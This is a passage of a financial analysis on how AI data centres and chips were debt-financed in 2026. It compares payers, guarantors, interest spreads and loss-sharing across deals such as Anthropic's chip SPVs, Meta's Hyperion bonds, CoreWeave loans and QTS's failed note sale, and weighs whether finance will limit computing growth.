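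The provision would also protect lenders who want to sell. If a junk rating raised the yield buyers demand by one percentage point, a fixed-rate loan with an average life of three years would lose about 2.5 cents on the dollar. If the interest on the loan rose by the same amount, its price would barely move.

Volta would pay the extra interest even though it cannot influence Anthropic's rating, which is the weakness of the design. Unless its contract passes the cost on to Anthropic, Volta's debt payments would rise just when its main source of income looked less secure. A higher interest rate compensates lenders only while the borrower can pay it. Requiring Volta to repay faster or hold more cash in reserve would protect them better in a bad outcome.

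Volta also couldn't easily wait for better terms, because it needed machines within months. JPMorgan began sounding out lenders in August, and Forkast gives completion dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 March 2027 for the two phases at Tydal. The debt was still on offer in mid-October, so the reported terms are good evidence of what lenders demanded but weaker evidence of what Volta finally paid.

### Why QTS could not sell $800 million of notes

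QTS wanted to sell notes in the private placement market, where life insurers and asset managers buy debt directly and usually hold it for years. The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026) reports that some investors thought the yield too low, while others had little room for more QTS debt. The company sold $100 million of seven-year notes, an eighth of the original plan. The remaining $200 million was a five-year bank loan that lenders had not yet priced.

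Weak tenants are an unlikely cause of the resistance. In July, KBRA (2026) gave a preliminary A+ rating to debt from one QTS borrower, which owns 12 finished data centres. Investment-grade technology companies rent all 12, with an average of 15 years left on their leases. The borrower faces no construction risk on these buildings, and its rents are below the market rate, which should make the space easier to re-let.

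Exposure limits can stop a sale even when investors like the borrower. Suppose an insurer with a $50 billion portfolio may hold no more than 0.5 per cent of it, or $250 million, in one company's debt. If it bought $200 million of QTS notes in earlier sales, it can buy only $50 million more, however high the yield. The insurer tends to keep the notes until they mature, so its capacity to buy more recovers slowly.

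QTS had used some of that room. It had sold $1.65 billion of notes in 2025 and another $800 million since, according to The Business Times. Together, those sales equalled more than 1 per cent of the 2025 volume of investment-grade private placements, which 智通财经 put at a little over $200 billion.

An investor would reach a limit on its exposure to one tenant or industry sooner than a limit on its exposure to one borrower. An investor that holds bonds from Meta, Hyperion and CleanSpark has lent to three borrowers but relies on Meta for all of its income from them. If more investors measure exposure by tenant or industry, a new developer with a well-known tenant will attract less new money than its status as a separate borrower suggests.

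Price was the other obstacle. The new notes paid 2.45 percentage points above benchmarks. A year earlier, QTS had paid 1.6 points above Treasuries for the same maturity, according to New Project Media's *FINANCING*. Some investors wanted an even higher spread. Blackstone refused because it borrows often through many companies, and a higher spread at QTS could have become the starting point for the next deal.

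The refusal made financial sense. Another half a percentage point of interest on $800 million would have cost QTS $4 million a year. If the same increase had spread to $10 billion of other Blackstone borrowing, it would have cost $50 million a year. QTS could also wait, because no building depended on the sale. It had planned to use the money to replace five-year bank loans that can stay in place.

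QTS had found plenty of buyers in other bond sales. In April it sold its first public investment-grade bonds, which Moody's rated Baa2, at 1.375 points above Treasuries, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Its August bonds for the Microsoft site drew about $23 billion of orders, around six times the amount on sale, compared with an average of 3.8 times for investment-grade bonds that year. But the August buyers got a yield of 7.228 per cent, close to that of a junk bond. The failed part of the November sale is therefore stronger evidence about one small group of buyers, and the price QTS offered them, than about whether anyone would lend to QTS.

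### Loans due from 2027 to 2029

QTS could keep its old bank loans in November, but a borrower whose loan is falling due must repay or replace it. Moody's warned on 27 October that a large volume of loans across many industries falls due between 2027 and 2029, EconoTimes reported. Many of the construction loans that developers took out in 2024 and 2025 will fall due in the same period, so data-centre owners will have to compete with borrowers in other industries for new lenders.

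Moody's also pointed out that a finished building may still lack power or paying users. Rent can start late if construction or the power connection is delayed, or if the tenant is not ready. A new lender will be reluctant to refinance a site that has not yet earned rent, so a delay can cause a default on the existing loan even if the tenant is able to pay.

Higher interest rates can make a site harder to refinance even if it opens on time. In the earlier example, the site with a strong tenant could support about $7.8 billion of debt at 6 per cent, but only about $7.1 billion at 7.5 per cent. If the developer had borrowed the full $7.8 billion for construction and then had to refinance at the higher rate, its owners would have to put in about $0.7 billion to repay the construction lenders, even with the same tenant and rent.

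Even strong portfolios face some refinancing risk. The QTS borrower that KBRA rated could have up to $7.9 billion of debt on which it pays only interest until maturity, so it will need to refinance nearly all of that debt. After allowing for some defaults and lower rents, KBRA expects rent to cover debt service 1.16 times during the first lease terms, but it says full repayment still depends on tenants extending their leases.

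Fund managers respond to such worries by pointing to their tenants. Blackstone says 96 per cent of the counterparties in its data-centre portfolio are investment grade, and most of the initial leases run for 15 to 20 years. Ares, another large private lender, says its leases last 12 to 15 years and tenants have no right to terminate them. Such leases make it much more likely that a lender will refinance the buildings, but they don't fix the interest rate on the new loan. Nor does this reassurance apply to a borrower like Volta, whose customer has signed for only six years.

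### Sales from June to December

On 15 October, Hoffman (2026) wrote in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that AI lenders were becoming noticeably more fearful and exasperated. Large deals followed in the following weeks, so it is hard to say that funding was scarce all autumn.

| Month in 2026 | Some of the large deals | Combined size |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's first chip notes, SpaceX's bonds | about $60 billion |
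| July | Meta's El Paso campus, a bridge loan for an Anthropic campus in Texas | about $27 billion |
| August | QTS's Microsoft site, CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 | about $6.5 billion |
| September | CleanSpark's notes | about $2.3 billion |
| October | Anthropic's second chip financing | $63 billion, mostly commitments for 2027 |
| November | SpaceX's chip leases, Meta's bonds | at least $64 billion |

These sums are far from complete, and a few very large deals largely determine which months look busy. Broader counts show steadier sales. Bank of America counted $270 billion of AI-related corporate debt by early July, and in late October EconoTimes put the year's total at $489 billion. If the two counts cover the same kinds of debt, sales averaged about $45 billion a month in the first half of the year and $55 billion a month from July to October. Without the $63 billion chip financing, the later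 average would be about $39 billion. A slow September could easily go unnoticed in either July-to-October average.

The $489 billion equals nearly 6 per cent of the investment-grade corporate bonds outstanding in the US, although some of it was probably loans or junk bonds. With that much debt, even investors who are not worried about AI companies' credit may reach the limit of how much of it they can hold.

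The calendar also affects monthly figures, because companies usually avoid selling bonds in late August and in the weeks before they publish quarterly results. Meta's large sales came at the end of October 2025, in April 2026 and in November 2026, so the lack of one in September is weak evidence about lenders' willingness to lend. A company that raised a lot in the spring may not need more by autumn.

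Lenders seem to have been reluctant to take on more AI debt. QTS and CleanSpark both paid higher yields than similar borrowers had paid earlier, and some of the banks behind the $63 billion financing considered withdrawing until Broadcom improved the terms. If borrowers had merely stayed away, investors would have been competing for fewer bonds, and yields should have fallen. But lenders were reluctant partly because of how much AI debt they already held, and a pause in sales would ease that concern even if the tenants' credit stayed the same.

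By early December large borrowers were raising money again, at higher prices. SpaceX had arranged its enlarged chip deal. On 30 November Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG were still offering lenders CoreWeave's new loan, backed by Meta's contract, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). They completed the sale within days, at a higher margin than in March.

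Despite the recovery, CoreWeave was still unwilling to sell unsecured notes at the yields investors wanted. TeraWulf plans to sell junk bonds for its Kentucky campus, where Anthropic is the tenant. The sale will show whether investors still demand concessions like those CleanSpark had to make.

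## What the deals have in common and where they differ

TeraWulf's planned bond sale has the same parts as most of these financings: a borrower that owns one site or one batch of chips, a compute buyer whose payments should repay the debt, and often a guarantor, a stronger firm that promises to help if the payments stop. The table lists the main deals since mid-2025. The compute buyer has an investment-grade rating in every row down to Saturn Funding Trust. In the next three rows only the guarantor has one, and in the rest neither had one when the deal was arranged.

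| Borrower and date | Debt | Payer | Guarantor | Asset | Length | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beignet Investor (Hyperion), October 2025 | $27.3 billion | Meta | Meta, for the resale value | buildings | to 2049 | 6.58% |
| Sopaipilla Investor (El Paso), July 2026 | $12.5 billion | Meta | Meta, for the resale value | buildings | leases of up to 20 years | 7.53% |
| CoreWeave, DDTL 4.0, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | none | chips | 6 years | about 5.9% |
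| CoreWeave, DDTL 4.5, December 2026 | $4.35 billion | Meta | none | chips | about 6 years | just under 7.5% |
| CleanSpark, September 2026 | $2.3 billion | Meta | none reported | building | 5 years | 8.25% |
| QTS, August 2026 | $3.9 billion | Microsoft | none reported | building | 5 years | 7.23% |
| Stack's New Mexico site, 2025 | about $18 billion | Oracle | none reported | buildings | – | not public |
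| Related Digital's Michigan site, by August 2026 | $14 billion | Oracle | none reported | buildings | – | – |
| Saturn Funding Trust, November 2026 | about $44 billion | SpaceX | none | chips | about 5 years | 7.67% to 8.26% on the main notes |
| Five Fluidstack sites, from October 2025 | $15.2 billion | Fluidstack | Google | buildings | 5 years at Lake Mariner | 7.75% at Lake Mariner |
| Anthropic's first chip SPV, A notes, June 2026 | $30 billion | Anthropic | Broadcom | chips | about 5 years | 5.75% on most of it |
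| Anthropic's second chip SPV, senior debt, October 2026 | about $42 billion | Anthropic | Broadcom | chips | about 5 years | not announced |
| Anthropic's first chip SPV, B notes | $4.5 billion | Anthropic | none | chips | about 5 years | 8.5% |
| Anthropic's second chip SPV, junior debt | about $18 billion | Anthropic | none | chips | – | not announced |
| CoreWeave, DDTL 3.0, July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | CoreWeave, in part | chips | 5 years | 9% with fees |
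| CoreWeave, DDTL 5.0, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | two firms below investment grade | CoreWeave | chips | over 5 years | a little over 8% |
| CoreWeave, DDTL 5.5, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Anthropic and two trading firms | CoreWeave | chips | 5 years | about 9.5% |
| xAI, June 2025 | $5 billion | xAI | none | xAI's own assets | 5 years | 12.5% on the notes |
| Valor's SPV for xAI | $3.5 billion | xAI | none at first, later SpaceX | chips | 5-year lease | not public |
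| Volta, October 2026 | about $5 billion sought | Anthropic | none reported | computing equipment | – | "high" |

Without Volta's unfinished loan, the debt adds up to about $261 billion.

| Investment-grade firm behind the payments | Debt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The payer | $135 billion | 52% |
| Only a guarantor | $87 billion | 33% |
| None | $39 billion | 15% |

The credit that seems to matter is that of whichever firm must pay if the lab using the machines does not. The lab's own credit does not decide who gets money. OpenAI and Anthropic have no investment-grade rating from the large agencies, yet they will use the capacity behind at least $144 billion of this debt. Lenders provided about $119 billion of that against a promise of payment from Oracle, Google or Broadcom.

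Deal sizes fit this reading. Four borrowers with an investment-grade firm behind them raised more than $25 billion each, while no borrower without one raised more than about $5 billion at once. The only exception was the junior part of October's chip financing, and only half of that clearly had a lender.

A list of completed deals leaves out the borrowers that lenders turned away. One small bond sale shows a borrower close to losing access to funding. Morgan Stanley has been trying to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, but few investors wanted them even after the bank roughly doubled the yield, according to 董, who cites the Wall Street Journal.

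### Two close comparisons

The A2 and B notes of Anthropic's first chip SPV come closest to a controlled test of the effect of Broadcom's support, because the lab, lease and chips are the same. But the gap of 2.75 percentage points between them reflects both that support and the B notes' junior rank. The October deal has the same problem, because Broadcom supports only the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the chips, and the unsupported debt is second-lien. Neither SPV sold supported and unsupported notes of equal rank, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

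CoreWeave's loans of March and May 2026 involved the same operator and type of asset but different customers. Lenders charged 2.25 percentage points more on the loan that relied on customers with weaker credit, and the gap would probably have been wider if CoreWeave had not guaranteed that loan. The loans also differed in size, and the customers with weaker credit have not been publicly named.

If the two gaps measure roughly the same thing, strong credit lowers the interest rate on a five-year chip loan by between 2.25 and 2.75 percentage points. This range is rough because a guarantee from Broadcom may not lower the rate as much as a contract with Meta. Differences in seniority could also explain much of the gap between the chip notes, so the CoreWeave comparison deserves more weight.

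Even the lower figure is much larger than the general rise in spreads. The spread over Treasuries was 0.625 points wider on Meta's El Paso bonds than on Hyperion's, and the margin over SOFR was 0.75 points higher on CoreWeave's second Meta loan than on the first. Both figures exclude changes in the benchmark rates. A customer with weak credit therefore added about three times as much to a borrower's spread as borrowing nine months later did.

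Both comparisons cover the price of borrowing, and all of the borrowers in them got funding. The best evidence on how customers' credit affects how much lenders will lend is still CoreWeave's 2024 loan, which financed up to 90 per cent of the equipment for investment-grade customers and 60 per cent for others.

### Deals that do not fit

CleanSpark paid 2.4 percentage points more than Meta to borrow for five years, although Meta will pay the rent. CoreWeave paid about the same premium for having much weaker customers in place of Meta. Having a strong tenant whose obligations start late can evidently raise a borrower's interest rate as much as having a weak tenant. Lake Mariner's interest rate of 7.75 per cent has a similar explanation, because Google owes nothing until each lease begins.

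Timing cannot explain the 8.26 per cent on SpaceX's chip notes, since SpaceX must pay whatever happens to the chips. Investors had recently lost money on SpaceX's bonds and had little experience of such a large chip lease. Timing also does not explain the cost of CoreWeave's first loan, which was 15 per cent in 2023, when Microsoft was probably the main customer behind the loan.

The price of Hyperion's bonds changed quickly even though the promise behind them stayed the same. At their sale, they yielded 2.25 points more than Treasuries, a spread nearer to Lake Mariner's 3.4 than to zero. They later traded at 110 cents on the dollar, with a spread of about 1.3 points. PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investors' magazine, wrote in its summer issue that investors priced the bonds closer to Treasuries than to AI. That was true when the spread was 1.3 points, but not at the sale, and it was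 no longer true by July.

Investors have also lent on a lab's promise alone. Epoch AI gives particular weight to the $4.5 billion of B notes because their buyers accepted direct exposure to Anthropic and its chips. They lent at 8.5 per cent, well below what xAI had paid a year earlier.

However, everyone who lent on these terms had some other reassurance. The B notes came with $30 billion of debt that Broadcom supported, so Broadcom already had a strong interest in Anthropic's survival. Blackstone, the only confirmed lender of the October junior debt, also owns Anthropic shares. OpenAI's contract supported a loan to CoreWeave, and CoreWeave guaranteed part of that loan. Volta had little to offer lenders besides Anthropic's contract, and was still looking for money in mid-October.

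### Who ends up with the loss

Each way round a lab's weak credit leaves the loss with somebody, and the deals differ most in who that is.

| Way round weak credit | Example | Who loses first if the lab stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| A rated intermediary | Oracle rents sites for OpenAI | Oracle's shareholders, then its bondholders |
| A supplier's guarantee | Broadcom and Anthropic's chips | Broadcom's shareholders, up to a cap |
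| A parent company | SpaceX and xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, then its bondholders |
| More equity | Valor's SPV for xAI | the SPV's owners, including Nvidia |
| A higher price | Anthropic's B notes | the lenders |

Oracle has made the longest commitment, and it can lose money even if OpenAI pays everything it has promised, because Oracle's leases outlast OpenAI's contract. Broadcom's obligation is easier to bear for its size, because it is capped and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. SpaceX's exposure has no such cap, because buying xAI made all of SpaceX's income, including Starlink's, available to pay xAI's debts.

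Equity protects lenders only up to a fixed amount. If the financing for Valor's chips was all debt, the owners would absorb the first $1.9 billion of losses, or 35 per cent of the cost. Chips can lose that share of their value within a few years, though the borrower would also have repaid some of the debt by then.

A higher interest rate protects lenders least. The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, and with level repayments each dollar stays on loan for about three years on average, so the extra interest comes to about 8 cents per dollar lent. An investor who lost everything on one such loan would need the extra interest from about 12 others of the same size, all repaid in full, to make up for it.

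Most of the stronger firms in the table also earn money from the AI boom, which makes their promises less independent than their ratings suggest. Pimco warns that prepayments, purchase commitments and supplier finance can create demand for AI infrastructure that may not last. If Anthropic failed, a life insurer that had guaranteed its rent would lose money, while Broadcom would lose money and a large customer.

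### If a large lab stopped paying

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying its chip leases soon after the second SPV had drawn about $60 billion, and the racks sold for $20 billion (an invented price). The senior lenders, who are owed $42 billion, would receive the $20 billion from the sale and about $22 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would lose all $18 billion they are owed, half of it Blackstone's.

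If the racks sold for a third of the debt, Broadcom would bear 55 per cent of the loss and private lenders 45 per cent. On the same assumption, the junior lenders in the June deal would bear only about a fifth of the loss. The newer structure therefore passes more of the loss from a default directly to investors.

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would face claims on the June notes and at the same time might not recover its direct loans to Anthropic. Fluidstack would lose Anthropic's payments at five sites with $15.2 billion of debt, and Google would have to pay rent or termination fees on the buildings wherever its guarantees had taken effect.

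If an AI lab failed, insurers such as Apollo's Athene would lose little on the supported notes they hold, as long as Broadcom could pay. A downgrade of Broadcom would still hurt them. Their other data-centre debt would probably fall in price as the lab's empty buildings and used chips came onto the market.

Banks bought the $6 billion of A1 notes and have promised the October SPV's senior loans. They plan to sell about half of those loans as bonds, but if Anthropic failed before the sale, they would be left holding all of them. Van Nieuwerburgh worries that lenders check a loan less carefully when they intend to sell it, and cites early research that finds this pattern in data-centre mortgages. This concern applies less to the October banks, because they bargained hard for better protection and plan to keep about half of the loans.

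#### Shadow borrowing

The damage could also reach sites unconnected to Anthropic. In March 2026 BIS economists used the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work like debt but mostly stay off a company's balance sheet. Hyperion has the structure they describe. Banks are exposed to such SPVs through credit lines, even when they did not make the main loan.

The BIS economists named three ways trouble could spread. Guarantors may have to pay, as Broadcom would in the example above. Private credit funds tend to lend freely in good times and pull back in bad ones, so a fund that had just lost money on Anthropic's chips might refuse a loan to a developer with Microsoft as its tenant. And SPVs whose loans fall due when funds are pulling back may be unable to refinance, even if their tenants are reliable.

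Their account is mainly about hyperscalers, but guarantees matter more when the payer is a lab. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion is worth little if Meta fails. Broadcom's guarantee protects lenders if a lab defaults, but it does so by shifting losses to Broadcom.

Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that until late 2025 the major AI companies paid for nearly all of their investment from profits, which insulated the building programme from credit markets. Now a lab's default could make lenders more cautious, and more cautious lenders could leave a healthy lab without the capacity it needs to grow.

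It is hard to judge how far this would spread beyond AI. In March Van Nieuwerburgh thought it premature to call the sector a systemic risk of the kind seen in past credit booms. He also found that shares in data-centre property companies used to move about half as much as the wider stock market and now move about as much, so they offer investors less protection in a general fall. By September he was more worried. He told reporters that the risks were "coming to a pension fund near you" and that it was becoming difficult to track who held them (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*).

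Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that risk differs between layers of the AI industry, so a chip maker with large profits can be sound even if a speculative data centre is not. They thought theories of credit-driven bubbles would become relevant if AI spending came to depend heavily on debt or circular financing. The deals since May have moved the industry closer to both conditions. The deals also tie the layers together, because Broadcom, one of the profitable chip makers, now guarantees debt whose repayment depends on an AI lab.

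#### The firms that appear several times

| Firm | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Meta | payer at Hyperion, El Paso and CleanSpark's site, and behind two CoreWeave loans |
| Google | guarantor of Fluidstack's leases and some of Anthropic's; supplier to Anthropic and part-owner of it |
| Broadcom | guarantor in both chip deals; lender and supplier to Anthropic |
| Blackstone | lender in both chip deals; owner of QTS; shareholder in Anthropic |
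| Apollo | leader of the June chip deal; lender behind xAI's chips; arranger of SpaceX's chip leases; owner of Athene |
| Blue Owl | manager of the funds that own most of Hyperion; owner of the New Mexico developer |
| Morgan Stanley | arranger of xAI's 2025 debt, the October chip loans, CoreWeave's December loan and Lambda's bonds |

Blackstone is also one of six financial firms with which Nvidia plans to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, partly to help customers buy its chips, according to 杨's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*. Blackstone could therefore have money at risk with the suppliers of both main kinds of AI chip. An arranger such as Morgan Stanley keeps less risk than a lender, but a few unsold loans can tie up the capital it needs for the next deal.

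Of the companies that pay in more than one deal, Meta has the strongest credit, and about $55 billion of the debt in the main table depends on it. On 30 October S&P changed the outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative, which means a downgrade has become more likely. S&P cited negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). Hyperion's bonds are rated one notch below Meta, so a cut to Meta's rating would probably lower theirs too.

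### Whether money will limit the growth of computing

In August 2026 Epoch AI argued that a lack of finance was unlikely to hold back frontier computing in the near term. It cited the nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's programme, much of it before the lab's revenue jumped. Epoch AI expected lending to become easier as the labs' revenue grew and the first deals built up a payment record. An important condition was that established suppliers would keep bearing part of the risk.

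Emmanuel Roman, Pimco's chief executive, was less confident at a conference in Hong Kong on 3 November. He estimated that AI companies would need about $2 trillion of financing a year, or $10 trillion over five years, and said this would eventually become too much, according to 钛媒体's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元* (2026). He compared it with an American bond market of about $12 trillion, presumably meaning corporate bonds, since that figure is too small to include government debt.

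Other estimates are lower. The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *Concrete, Silicon, & Leverage*, expects hyperscalers and data-centre operators to issue $4 trillion of debt in five years, 1.4 times the size of the global private credit market. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports that Van Nieuwerburgh's final paper puts all investment in AI infrastructure at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. His March draft put it at $8.2 trillion.

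| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | debt | next five years | $4 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | all investment, including companies' own cash | 2025 to 2032 | $10.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Roman | financing | next five years | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |

Roman's figure of $2 trillion a year looks high. At $41 billion a gigawatt, it would pay for nearly 50 gigawatts a year, about the capacity of all the data centres now running in the United States. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs forecast of $1.6 trillion of AI capital spending in 2031, and companies will pay for part of that themselves. But even Tunguz's $0.8 trillion a year is well above the pace of 2026, when AI companies had issued $489 billion of debt by late October.

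Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, told the same conference that he was reassured by demand for computing far exceeding supply. He named Meta, Google, Oracle, SpaceX and Anthropic as companies that were selling shares or going public. AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026) reports that he expected most large technology companies to raise more capital, and thought more expensive financing and scepticism would slow the pace without reversing it. EconoTimes' *Blackstone's Jon Gray Expects AI Demand to Spur More Tech Fundraising* (2026) notes that he gave no totals or schedule.

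SpaceX, Anthropic and Oracle raised about $218 billion from share sales in 2026, nearly half as much as the whole industry's debt up to late October, and Meta plans to raise another $95 billion. Equity makes lenders safer, but raising it depends on share prices, and OpenAI's struggle to raise $20 billion suggests that investors will not buy shares in every lab.

Both men have a financial interest in the answer. Blackstone earns money by arranging and providing this capital, and Pimco benefits when borrowers must pay more. Roman also called AI financing deals attractive and said Pimco had more coming. Roman's warning is about the total five years from now, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's claim about the near term.

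They do differ on how to interpret the autumn's events. Epoch AI wrote before some of the October banks considered withdrawing. The deal still closed at nearly twice the size of June's, with a smaller share guaranteed, which supports Epoch AI's view. It also needed a higher interest rate and stronger protection for the banks, as one would expect from Roman's argument. Comments by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, support both sides. Ma reports that he warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. He then said the October deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth".

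Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop much building. If a developer borrowed the whole $41 billion cost of a gigawatt of capacity, one more percentage point of interest would cost about $410 million a year. CoreWeave charges $20 billion to $25 billion a year for that much capacity on long contracts, so the extra interest would be about 2 per cent of that revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh also told reporters that higher rates would not deter much development.

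Limits on how much debt lenders may hold are a more serious obstacle, because borrowers cannot overcome them by offering a higher yield. Ma cites a large European bank that has nearly reached its limit on lending to the technology sector. Meta told shareholders that it would be prudent to raise money before other companies used up the available funds. A company with Meta's finances would have little reason to hurry if it expected only the cost of borrowing to change.

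Bank of America's analysts took a middle position in late October. They thought capital was still ample for investment-grade companies and for projects that suppliers guarantee. These two groups account for 85 per cent of the debt in the main table. If the analysts are right, a shortage would first affect borrowers like Volta and Lambda, and labs could keep growing as long as Google, Broadcom and others were willing to guarantee more projects.

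The planned sale of about $21 billion of bonds from the October deal, perhaps in early 2027, will test these positions. If investors buy the bonds at or below the maximum yield the banks have promised, Epoch AI's argument will have held for a much larger deal in a worse market. If the banks have to sell at a loss or keep the loans, they will have less capacity to lend to the next lab, even with Broadcom's guarantee.
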